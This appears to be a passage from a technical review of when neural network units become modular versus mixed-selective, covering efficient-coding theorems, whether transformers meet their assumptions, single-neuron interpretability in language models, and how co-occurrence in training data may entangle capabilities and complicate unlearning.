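| −0.5 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 0.5 |

A linear code has to add the same bias in every example, and that bias must be large enough for the worst case. The 2022 argument depends on this bias. A *rectified pair*, with activities max(0, u) and max(0, −u), adds only the amount each example requires.

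### The counterexample

The corrected paper includes a case in which the theorem fails without the linearity assumption. Two independent sources are uniform between −1 and 1, and four units code their sum and difference:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

activities: max(0, u), max(0, −u), max(0, v), max(0, −v)

Every unit depends on both sources. The readout subtracts within each pair to get u and v, then rotates them back into s₁ and s₂ without error. Only one unit of each pair is active at a time, so the squared activities add up to u² + v², which equals s₁² + s₂² and averages 2/3.

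| Code | Squared readout weights | Activity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear code | 4 | 4/3 |
| Rectified pairs for s₁ and s₂ | 4 | 2/3 |
| Rectified pairs for u and v | 4 | 2/3 |

The linear code's 4/3 is the sum of 1/3 from the variance of the activities and 1 from the squared biases. The signal contributes twice as much in the rectified pairs as in the linear code, because each unit carries it only half the time and needs a stronger response to keep the readout weights small. But the rectified pairs have no bias contribution.

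Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code with the same readout norm can use less than 2/3. They compare each example with its mirror image, in which both sources have the opposite sign. The activities in the two examples must differ by a certain amount for the readout to distinguish them. Nonnegative activities produce that difference most efficiently when no unit is active in both examples. Rectified pairs achieve this, but a linear unit generally cannot, because its activities in the two examples always sum to twice its bias.

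Whittington and colleagues do not include the code in the middle row, which uses as much energy as the mixed code. The counterexample therefore shows only that energy may no longer favour separation once units can respond nonlinearly, not that it favours mixing.

### What this means for the range theorem

The 2024 theorem also covers only affine codes (linear codes with biases), not rectified units. It states this assumption, so its proof needs no such correction.

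Each variable in the cup and shoe pictures takes the value 1 or −1. One code has a unit for each variable, and another has a unit for each combination, such as a unit active only for a cup on the left. A linear readout can recover both variables from either code. The table compares the two codes by their activity penalty plus squared output weights, with λ = 1.

| Correlation | One unit per variable | One unit per combination |
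|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| 0.8 | 5.66 | 5.06 |
| 0.99 | 5.66 | 4.27 |

All four combinations occur in every row, so separate units are the best linear code in each. No modular code of any kind has a cost below 5.66. When the variables are correlated, the mixed code still has a lower cost, because units for rare combinations can be very active while adding little to the average cost, and high activity allows small output weights.

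These figures, like the counterexample, leave out the input weights. When the penalty on a single ReLU layer includes them, one unit per variable again has the lower penalty at λ = 1 and a correlation of 0.8 (6.93 versus 9.71). At λ = 0.01, the mixed code still has the lower penalty (0.51 versus 0.57). This may help explain why correlation alone caused some mixing in the what-where network.

The theorem on categories still holds after the correction and needs no extra assumption, because when each category has its own yes/no variable, any response to the categories is already a weighted sum of those variables.

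The corrected paper is not quite consistent about deep networks. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for nonlinear codes is empirical, but they still write that the theory applies directly to the last hidden layer of a ReLU network because that layer feeds the output linearly. The counterexample also has a linear readout, so that reason is not sufficient. Their deep networks did separate six independent sources, but the theorem does not explain why.

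### Optimising similarities instead of activities

*Convex Efficient Coding* appeared in January 2026 and then at ICLR 2026. In it, Dorrell and colleagues change what the optimisation is about. Instead of choosing each unit's activity, they choose the similarity between every two examples:

Q_ij = z_i · z_j

Here z_i lists the activities of all units in example *i*. The activity cost is the average of the diagonal entries of Q, and the smallest possible output weights depend only on Q and the required outputs.

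This makes the problem *convex*, meaning that the average of any two permitted solutions is also permitted, and its objective value is no higher than the average of theirs. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

The original problem lacks this property. Suppose that in one code unit 1 represents s₁ and unit 2 represents s₂, and that a second code swaps them. The two codes are equally good, but if you average them, both units represent (s₁ + s₂)/2, and no readout can recover s₁ and s₂. The two codes have the same Q, so averaging their similarities leaves Q unchanged. To average two different Qs, you can place both populations side by side and multiply every activity by √½.

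Side-by-side populations require more units, so the general method assumes more units than datapoints. Most trained networks have far fewer units than that. Capping the number of units makes the problem non-convex again, but if the best code without a cap uses few enough units to fit under the cap, it is still the best code. This is true of modular autoencoders, which is why one spare unit was enough for the range condition.

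Deciding whether a given Q could come from nonnegative activities is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, despite the convexity.

### Inputs that mix the sources

In the 2024 theorem, the network's input is the sources themselves or a rotation of them. In the new theorem, the input is x = As, where s is the vector of sources and each column of the matrix A is the direction in which one source moves the input. These directions no longer have to be perpendicular. The network is still a linear autoencoder with nonnegative activities, but it must now reproduce x.

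The test again compares the convex hull of the mean-subtracted sources with an ellipse, but the ellipse now depends on A:

F = λD(AᵀA)D − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ

Σ is the covariance table of the sources. D is diagonal, and its entry for source *j* is 1/d_j², where d_j is the strength with which the best modular code responds to that source:

d_j⁴ = λ(AᵀA)_jj / (⟨s̄_j²⟩ + (min s̄_j)² + λ[(AᵀA)⁻¹]_jj)

The best code is modular if and only if the hull contains the ellipse and the two touch only where a single source reaches its lowest value. When the columns of A are perpendicular and have length 1, F reduces to the table in the 2024 theorem. According to Dorrell and colleagues, this condition for modularity is the first necessary and sufficient condition for a problem of this kind, called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation.

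Two sources make the effect of A easier to see. Let both have variance σ² and lowest value −m, and let their directions in the input have length 1 and an angle between them with cosine *c*. The diagonal entries of F are still m², and the off-diagonal entry is

F₁₂ = −⟨s̄₁s̄₂⟩ + c(σ² + m²) + 2λc/(1 − c²)

Only the first term appears in the 2024 theorem. The other two arise because sources that move the input in similar directions can share output weights. A unit that encodes the sum of two such sources reduces the weight penalty when *c* is positive, and one that encodes their difference reduces it when *c* is negative.

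For two independent sources that are uniform between −1 and 1, the hull is a square, and separate units are best as long as F₁₂ lies between −1 and 1. This gives the following limits:

| λ | Angles at which separate units are best |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 41° to 139° |
| 0.1 | 53° to 127° |
| 1 | 73° to 107° |

Independent sources with every corner present can therefore end up in mixed units if their input directions are too closely aligned or opposed.

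Alignment can also prevent mixing. In the dataset with the values −1, 0 and 1 that lacks (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the best code is mixed when the inputs are perpendicular, because a unit for the sum needs only a small bias. When the inputs point in partly opposite directions, the weight cost favours a unit for the difference instead. For λ close to 0, the two effects cancel enough at angles between 120° and 145° that separate units are the best code.

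Dorrell and colleagues confirmed both effects numerically. In one simulated dataset, the units were modular for perpendicular inputs and mixed for partly opposed ones. In another, perpendicular inputs gave mixed units and aligned inputs gave modular ones. Predicting whether a dataset will produce mixed units therefore requires knowing how the sources enter the layer, as well as which combinations of source values occur.

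### When the best code has only one set of units

The ellipse condition used for grid cells applies to any nonnegative code. If it holds, the only rotations that keep all activities nonnegative are those that reorder the units.

Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with two units that each respond around one position on a line. When the two preferred positions are far enough apart, the responses are unique. When the responses overlap more, a rotation produces two different response curves with the same similarities.

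The result assumes that all the best codes share one similarity matrix. A convex cost does not guarantee this, so the proof requires a strictly convex cost, which has a single lowest point. For the uncorrelated cup and shoe pictures, a code with one unit per variable and a code with one unit per combination both reach the lowest possible cost, 5.66, but their similarity matrices differ. A cup on the left and a cup on the right share an active unit in the first code and none in the second.

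### One unit or two for a single variable

Rectified pairs are common in the retina, where ON cells respond to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases. Many other neurons code a variable with a single kind of response. To find out when a pair is worthwhile, Dorrell and colleagues considered all nonnegative codes for a single variable I that have a linear readout and an output bias. They minimized the activity plus the squared output weights.

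If the lowest value of I is zero, the best code has only one kind of unit when

Prob(I = 0) > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²)

The reason is a trade-off between the two kinds of unit. Raising the threshold of a single ON unit that is silent at I = 0 by a small amount *b* reduces its activity whenever I is larger than zero. This lowers the cost in proportion to *b* times the mean of I, divided by the root mean square of I. But an OFF unit must now signal I = 0, which raises the cost in proportion to *b* times the square root of Prob(I = 0). If zeros are common enough, the increase is larger than the reduction.

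Suppose I is zero with probability *p* and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Its mean is (1 − p)/2 and the mean of its square is (1 − p)/3, so the condition becomes

p > 3(1 − p)/4,  or  p > 3/7

One kind of unit is therefore enough once zeros make up more than about 43% of the examples. With no extra zeros and λ = 1, a pair of units that splits the range at 0.5 has a loss of 0.82, compared with 1.15 for a single unit. In simulations, the range covered by the OFF units shrank as zeros became more common, and the OFF units disappeared at the predicted threshold.

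The features in the toy models of superposition have exactly this distribution. This suggests, though the paper does not show it, that a network with enough units and a penalty on activity would code such a feature with one kind of unit once the feature is absent from more than 43% of examples. That unit's activity is linear in the feature and needs no bias, so the linear assumption loses nothing for a single sparse feature.

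The inference fails for sparse features that usually occur together. Suppose two yes/no features each occur in 10% of examples and both occur in 8%. With λ = 1 and input weights excluded from the energy, two separate units have a total energy of 1.26. Adding a unit for the combination, and halving the activity of the other two whenever both features are present, lowers the total to 1.20. For two equally common sparse features, such a unit saves energy when more than half of the examples with one feature also contain the other, even if all four combinations occur.

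## Whether ReLU networks and transformers meet the assumptions

The theorems on modular units describe the optimal code when activity is nonnegative, activity and weights are both penalized, the code is linear in the sources apart from biases, reconstruction is near-exact, and there are more units than sources. Practical networks meet some of these conditions and violate others. Training may also end at a code that isn't optimal.

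A *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads this list and adds its result to it. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while *feedforward layers* process each token separately. If x is the residual stream of one token, a feedforward unit computes

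activity = φ(w · x)

and adds its activity times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The function φ was a ReLU in the first transformers, so a feedforward layer resembles the hidden layer of an ordinary ReLU network. The residual stream has no such function, and its "units" are simply the positions in the list.

| Assumption | Ordinary ReLU network | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
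| Nonnegative activity | Yes | With ReLU yes, with GELU nearly, with gated units no | No |
| Activity cost | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Weight cost | Often | Usually | Only on the layers that read and write it |
| Code linear in the sources | At best in late layers | Not in general | Possibly, for many features |
| Near-exact reconstruction | On easy tasks | No | No |
| More units than sources | Depends on the task | Disputed | Probably not |
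| Training finds the best code | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

### Activity below zero

Many transformers replaced the ReLU with GELU, a smooth curve that dips to about −0.17 before it rises. Activity is then almost nonnegative. Most recent language models use *gated units*, which multiply two weighted sums:

activity = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),  SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^−t^)

SiLU is another smooth variant of the ReLU. If the gate's sum g · x is 3 and the other sum is −2, the activity is SiLU(3) × (−2), or about −5.7. A gated unit can therefore have strongly positive or strongly negative activity, and it needs no bias to keep its activity above zero. In the theory, mixed units incur a high penalty because they need that bias.

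Large negative activity occurs in trained models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John". When the unit's gate is open, its activity is always negative, so it adds a negative multiple of its output vector.

The effect of the activation function is clearer in smaller networks. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks with two activation functions: softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, and tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. They then compared two tasks that have no computation in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to judge which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. For each unit, they measured how much its activity varied in one task relative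 to the other. By this measure, 74% of the softplus units specialised in one of these two tasks, compared with 30% of the tanh units.

The result fits the theory's emphasis on nonnegativity but doesn't isolate its effect, because tanh also levels off at both ends while softplus keeps rising as its input grows.

Saha and colleagues argue that the tanh networks may still be modular in a way that is not visible in single units. Suppose one task uses a signal *a*, another uses a signal *b*, and two units have the activities (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Deleting either unit damages both signals. But removing only the activity along the direction (1, 1) eliminates *a* and leaves *b* unchanged. The two functions occupy separate *subspaces*, meaning separate sets of directions in the population's activity.

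The researchers looked for such subspaces by learning a transformation of the activity, setting one block of the transformed coordinates to zero at every time step, and transforming back. Their score is high when removing each block impairs performance on one task but not the other.

| What the researchers could remove | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
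| Directions found by any bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for the best groups of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. This gap between units and directions is expected under the separation theory, because a rotation changes neither penalty when activity can be negative. But the tanh scores are below the softplus scores at every level, so a linear map undoes only part of the mixing.

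The researchers also found separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and semantics in language models. They tested these subspaces mainly by retrieval, for example by checking whether an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace share its style. Retrieval can show that the subspaces carry different information, but it is weaker evidence than removing a subspace and measuring the damage.

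Activations in the residual stream can be positive or negative, so the theory gives no reason to expect its individual coordinates to code single variables. Any modularity there is more likely to be in subspaces.

### Penalties in ordinary training

Standard training penalises weights through weight decay but rarely penalises activity. The two codes below, for two independent sources uniform between −1 and 1, show the effect of not penalising activity.

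| Units | Squared connection weights | Squared biases | Activity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + √2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + √2 | 4 | 4 | 4.67 |

If only the connection weights are penalised, the modular and mixed codes incur the same penalty, so training does not favour separate units. If weight decay also applies to the biases, it favours separate units, because the mixed code needs a larger bias, which accounts for the entire difference in activity penalty between the two codes. Weight decay can therefore replace an activity penalty to some extent. But many training recipes exempt biases from decay, and the feedforward layers of Llama and Qwen, two widely used families of open language models, have no biases.

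The noise experiments by Qian and colleagues showed that dropout has an effect similar to a penalty on activity, but many large language models train without dropout. In the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the list of values to a fixed overall size before each layer uses it, so larger values are not penalised. Rotating the list also leaves its size unchanged.

### Linearity, accuracy and the number of units

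A feedforward unit computes a nonlinear function, and a gated unit is particularly well suited to mixing. When its gate is well above zero, SiLU(t) is close to t, so the unit's activity is close to the product of the two sums. If one sum follows s₁ and the other follows s₂, the unit codes s₁ × s₂, which is nonlinear mixed selectivity. The theorem does not apply even to a ReLU layer with a linear readout if the layer's units are nonlinear in the sources, as the counterexample with rectified pairs showed. The residual stream comes closer to meeting the assumption of linearity because it is a sum of the layers' outputs. It is therefore linear in the activities of the feedforward units, though not necessarily in the variables a person would name.

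Language models also fail to meet the assumption of near-exact reconstruction. They are trained to predict the next token, not to recover every variable behind the text, and the loss weights errors on a combination of variables by how often that combination occurs. A language model may therefore get rare combinations wrong, in which case the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

Whether there are more units than sources is harder to settle, because nobody has a complete list of the variables that each layer handles. According to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues the effects of pushing single units, the model Qwen3-8B has 36 feedforward layers with 12,288 units each, or 442,368 in all. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

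Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions, while the feedforward units (often called MLP neurons) do not. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs compression more, that overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more work than it was worth. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components and found fewer active feedforward components than units, though that count depends on the method finding all the components. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit that gives this view some theoretical support. For certain families of yes/no tasks, computing the outputs takes a wider network than storing them does.

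If Linsefors is right, the assumption about numbers could hold for feedforward layers even in a model that stores more facts than it has units. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A combination of units can therefore represent a fact even if none of them is specific to it.

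### Units that learn fastest

A network that met every other assumption could still fail to learn the optimal code, because training also favours solutions that the network can learn quickly. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) analysed this effect in *Make Haste Slowly*, using a ReLU network with no penalty on activity or weights.

The network received an item and one of three contexts, and had to output the item's properties. Some properties held in every context, and others applied in only one. Every item occurred in every context. The researchers trained the network by gradient descent from small starting weights and then looked for a simpler network that learned in exactly the same way. The simpler network consists of linear pathways that switch on and off according to a fixed rule, so its learning dynamics can be solved mathematically.

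Four pathways reproduced the ReLU network's learning curve. One was active in all three contexts, and each of the others was active in two. No unit in the ReLU network was specific to one context.

The proof depends on the fact that a pathway learns faster when its inputs and target outputs are more strongly correlated over the examples on which it is active. For a property that holds in every context, a unit active in all three contexts learns from three times as many examples as a unit active in one. Shared units therefore reduce the error first, leaving less for specialised units to correct.

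The proof also depends on limiting the possible switching rules. A single hidden layer cannot contain a unit that is active for item 1 in context 1 and item 2 in context 2 but inactive for the other two pairings, because that unit would have to compute XOR on its own. This leaves units that switch by context and units that respond to a single example. Jarvis and colleagues ruled out the single-example units mathematically and compared the last two candidates by simulation.

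Adding contexts made the units more mixed. With five contexts, each context pathway was active in four of them. A network with two hidden layers also kept the shared pathways, although its learning curve varied across 100 runs and it matched the simpler network less exactly.

These units have a clear structure, but they are mixed-selective even though their activity is nonnegative and every combination of the task variables occurs. The experiment therefore shows that those two conditions are not enough to make units modular. It didn't include an energy cost, so it doesn't show what effect one would have. Such a cost might separate the shared units later in training, or training might stop before that happens.

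### The optimiser's coordinates

Most transformers are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. The result therefore depends on the coordinates in which the weights are written. If the gradients for two weights are 3 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first weight 30 times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both equally far. If the same weights are instead described by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, the gradients are 2.19 and 2.05. Adam's first step again changes both coordinates equally, but this moves only the first of the original weights.

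Earlier work had found that Adam and related methods are less biased than gradient descent towards overly simple solutions. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) attributes the loss of this advantage under rotation to the separate scaling of each coordinate, and restores the advantage by first changing the coordinates.

The usual coordinates matter when training language models with Adam. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Adam trained a transformer with 124 million weights less well when the researchers rotated its weight space. Rotating all the weights together did more harm than rotating each layer separately. ResNet image networks were less sensitive to rotation. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports a similar loss of performance for a GPT-2 model of about the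 same size.

Adam therefore gives single units and positions a special status that does not depend on nonnegative activity or energy. This could help explain why some dimensions of the residual stream align with features, even though the architecture treats rotated versions of the stream alike.

Adam can be sensitive to the coordinates without favoring meaningful ones. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies a matrix-fitting problem in which rotating the coordinates leaves the loss unchanged. The rotation changed the matrix fitted by Adam by about a third of its size, while the matrix fitted by gradient descent stayed the same up to rounding errors. But over 12 problems, the original coordinates were no better on average than rotated ones for recovering the right answer. The random starting weights have the same distribution in every rotated set of coordinates, so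 no set can be best for Adam on average. If Adam aligns units with sources in a real network, something else must first link the sources to the coordinates, such as an activation function that acts on each unit separately.

### Single neurons in language models

For several years, most researchers thought single neurons in language models were too mixed to study directly. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Its best-known example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

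In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped describe the original InceptionV1 neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to a news report by Newsroom America (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. The neuron therefore counts as mixed if the list of sources contains "cat" and "car", but as modular if the list contains the V shape instead.

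Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They treat each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate *poles*. Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how much weak activity you include and on what you count as one thing.

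Counting each pole separately makes neurons look more modular than they are under the definition used here. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs could differ, and a neuron that codes one feature when positive and another when negative is mixed-selective. This is the same arrangement as two features in opposite directions in the toy models of superposition. A neuron with one main job can also have related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

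*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of feedforward units. Switching off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activity on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and another model could use a description to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching that neuron off.

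These tests show that short descriptions capture much of what neurons do, but not that each neuron depends on only one variable. It is also easier to distinguish a neuron's preferred passages from random text than from closely related text. A small average increase in loss can also come from large errors on rare inputs. If the whole 2.9% increase came from 1% of tokens that previously had average loss, the loss on those tokens would almost quadruple.

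*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see whether the sparsity holds in other models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked for this in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

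Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers.

This measure captures little of the mixing on the input side. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled or reversed, so its output can be consistent even if unrelated inputs activate it. The "John" neuron responds to questions about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single meaning, but deleting it would remove a contribution to both facts. Neurons can still be useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026)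 reports that selected neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than trained classifiers.

Other researchers object to the broader conclusion. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points to the prompts on which researchers test neurons. Interpretability is meant partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside the training data, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail.

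The evidence from language models bears on whether units specialise, not on whether an activity penalty causes them to. If Cammarata's estimate is roughly right, most poles have one main job even though gated units can be negative and ordinary training does not penalise activity. That would suggest a cause other than the one in the theorems. To test the theorems' explanation, researchers could train copies of one language model with and without an activity penalty, remove text that combines two chosen features from the training data of half the copies, and compare how many units respond to both features.

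## Predicting entangled capabilities from co-occurrence

No published study appears to have removed one combination of two capabilities from a language model's training text and then tried to delete one of the capabilities. The theory predicts the outcome if you treat each capability as a yes/no source that a document either needs or does not. Counting the documents that need each combination would then show which capabilities are likely to share units.

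Applying the linear theory to a language model's capabilities is an extrapolation. A capability such as programming consists of several skills, some of which other capabilities also use, so it is not a single number. A language model predicts tokens rather than recovering a list of capabilities, and its units need not be linear. The calculations below show what the linear theory implies for co-occurrence counts.

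### Three invented corpora

Each corpus has 10,000 documents, and A and B are two capabilities. A separate unit's activity is 1 when a document needs its capability and 0 otherwise. The mixed units respond to A and B with strengths of 1 or −1, so they code each capability as strongly as the separate units do.

| | Each also occurs alone | B never without A | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9,000 | 9,050 | 9,000 |
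| A only | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| B only | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Both | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Activity cost, two separate units | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.100 |
| Activity cost, cheapest mixed unit | 0.370 (A plus B) | 0.005 (A without B) | 0.100 (A plus B) |
| Best linear code | Separate | Mixed | Separate |

In the first corpus, 95% of the documents that need one capability also need the other, yet the theory predicts separate units. Without a bias, a unit for "A without B" would have an activity of −1 in the 50 documents that need only B, so it needs a bias of 1, which raises its cost to 1.01.

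The second corpus differs from the first only in those 50 documents, which now need neither capability. The unit for "A without B" no longer needs a bias, and its cost falls to 0.005. This pattern arises whenever one capability is a special case of another, as when A is programming and B is writing software exploits.

Mixing can save energy even when the correlation between A and B is low. Suppose half of all documents need A, and 1% need B, always together with A. The correlation is only 0.10, but the mixed unit still uses less energy than the separate units, at 0.49 against 0.51. Whether mixing saves energy depends on the empty cell, which here is "B without A". When B never occurs without A, the unit for "A without B" saves twice the share of documents that need both.

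In the third corpus, separate and mixed units have the same activity penalty, so the weight penalty decides between them. Dorrell and colleagues proved that the weight penalty is lowest when the lists of unit responses to the two sources are perpendicular. Negative responses would require a bias, and without them only separate units meet that condition. The best code therefore has separate units, even though one cell is empty. For capabilities that most documents do not need, the cells to check are those for documents that need one capability but not the other.

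### Deleting the unit for B

Suppose a network trained on the second corpus has one unit for B and one for "A without B". It reads out A by adding their activities.

| Documents | Unit for B | Unit for "A without B" | A before deletion | A after deleting the unit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (9,050) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only (50) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both (900) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting the unit for B removes A from 900 of the 950 documents that need it. The other 50 are unaffected, so testing A only on documents that do not need B would miss the damage. In the programming example, the model could still write ordinary software but might fail at the ordinary programming involved in repairing a security hole.

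The damage also depends on the weight cost, because this code needs larger weights than separate units do. Its total cost is slightly lower than that of separate units at λ = 0.01 (0.121 against 0.128), but higher at λ = 0.1 (0.68 against 0.55). The best code at λ = 0.1 still mixes A and B, but more weakly, so deletion should do less damage.

### Cells that are almost empty

According to the linear theory, the empty cell matters more than the correlation. But the prediction of separate units for the first corpus relies on 50 documents, 0.5% of the total. In the simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, a network that tolerated errors ignored a corner that occurred twice as often.

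A ReLU unit for "A without B" could stay silent in those 50 documents. This unit and a unit for B would have a total expected squared activity of 0.10 instead of 0.19, but the network would wrongly detect A in the 50 documents, an expected squared error of 0.005. Ignoring weights, the mixed code is better unless training penalises squared errors at least about 18 times as heavily as squared activity.

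Nonlinear units can also mix A and B without causing any errors. Suppose a network has one unit for "A only", one for "B only" and one for "both". At λ = 1, with input weights excluded from the penalty, its total loss is 1.13, compared with 1.23 for one unit per capability. When the penalty includes input weights, one unit per capability is better at λ = 0.01, and one unit per combination is better at λ = 0.001. Deleting the "both" unit would damage A in 900 documents, so a strong correlation could entangle capabilities in a nonlinear network even when every combination of A and B occurs.

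It is also hard to tell whether a cell is empty. If a classifier wrongly marks one document in 1,000 as needing B, about nine of the 9,050 documents that need neither will appear to need only B. If one document in 10,000 truly needs only B, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

### Empty cells in sparse autoencoders

The closest evidence about an empty cell comes from absorption in sparse autoencoders. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. When one feature, present in 5% of examples, occurred only together with another, present in 25%, the latent for the rare feature absorbed the common one. The result is the code in the deletion example.

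The researchers found the same pattern in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent responds to most tokens that start with S but not to "short", which has its own latent. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. As in the deletion example, the general feature was damaged where the specific one was present.

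Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, tested two correlated features that could occur together, separately or not at all. The second feature occurred in 20% of the examples that contained the first and in 10% of the others. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature learned both correctly. An autoencoder with only one latent added part of the second feature to the first unless the penalty on activity was high.

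Both results fit the range prediction, but the two experiments do not isolate range because the correlation also differed between them. It was about 0.40 with the empty cell and 0.13 without it. In addition, a sparse autoencoder is a separate network with its own penalty on activity, so its latents do not show whether the language model's own units are modular or mixed-selective.

Image generators offer a rougher parallel. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports that methods for removing a concept often suppress harmless concepts that appear with it, such as "person" when the removed concept is nudity. Nudity never appears without a person, so one of the four combinations is missing, but the researchers did not vary which combinations occurred.

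Removing a concept can also damage concepts that resemble it. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), some methods for removing horses from image models left the models able to generate horses from prompts about jockeys, saddles and racetracks. Methods that prevented this made images of donkeys and zebras worse. Donkeys and zebras resemble horses but need not appear in the same pictures, so co-occurrence alone would not identify every concept at risk.

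### Distances between what to forget and what to keep

*Machine unlearning* removes chosen knowledge (the *forget set*) from a trained model while keeping the rest (the *retain set*). According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), standard methods work well on isolated knowledge, such as biographies of invented authors, but damage harmless expertise closely related to a hazardous subject. Researchers have tried to predict this damage from how entangled the two sets are.

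Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, defined an entanglement score for image classifiers:

score = (spread of retain set + spread of forget set) / (½ × (d_R² + d_F²))

The spread is the average squared distance of a set's examples from their own mean, measured in the network's last hidden layer. The distances from each set's mean to the mean of all the data are d_R and d_F. For two sets of equal size, each with a spread of 1, the score is 2 if their means are two units apart and 8 if they are one unit apart.

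The researchers chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores. Every unlearning method they tested did worse on highly entangled sets. Methods that trained the network to mislabel forgotten images did especially badly, perhaps because the network then gave similar images in the retain set the same wrong labels.

The score measures neither the correlation nor the range of the sources. It also cannot distinguish modular from mixed units, because rotating the activity changes what each unit codes for but leaves all the distances the same.

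The forget sets in these tests contained different images, some of which could have been harder to forget for other reasons. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and changed the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia articles. They varied the share of training steps, from none to all, in which they steered biology into a small group of units and attention heads. The more steps included this steering, the further apart the model's activity on biology articles and its activity on other articles became.

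They then removed biology with three standard methods and compared the models at the same increase in biology loss. Under two methods, the loss on unrelated topics rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the most disentangled ones. Under the third, it rose about 1.3 times as much, but the standard errors overlapped. Two of the three methods gave the same ordering for medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closer to biology.

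This is good evidence that shared structure increases the damage, although the training method may have changed other properties of the models. All six models were trained on the same articles, so the experiment does not test whether missing combinations cause the sharing.

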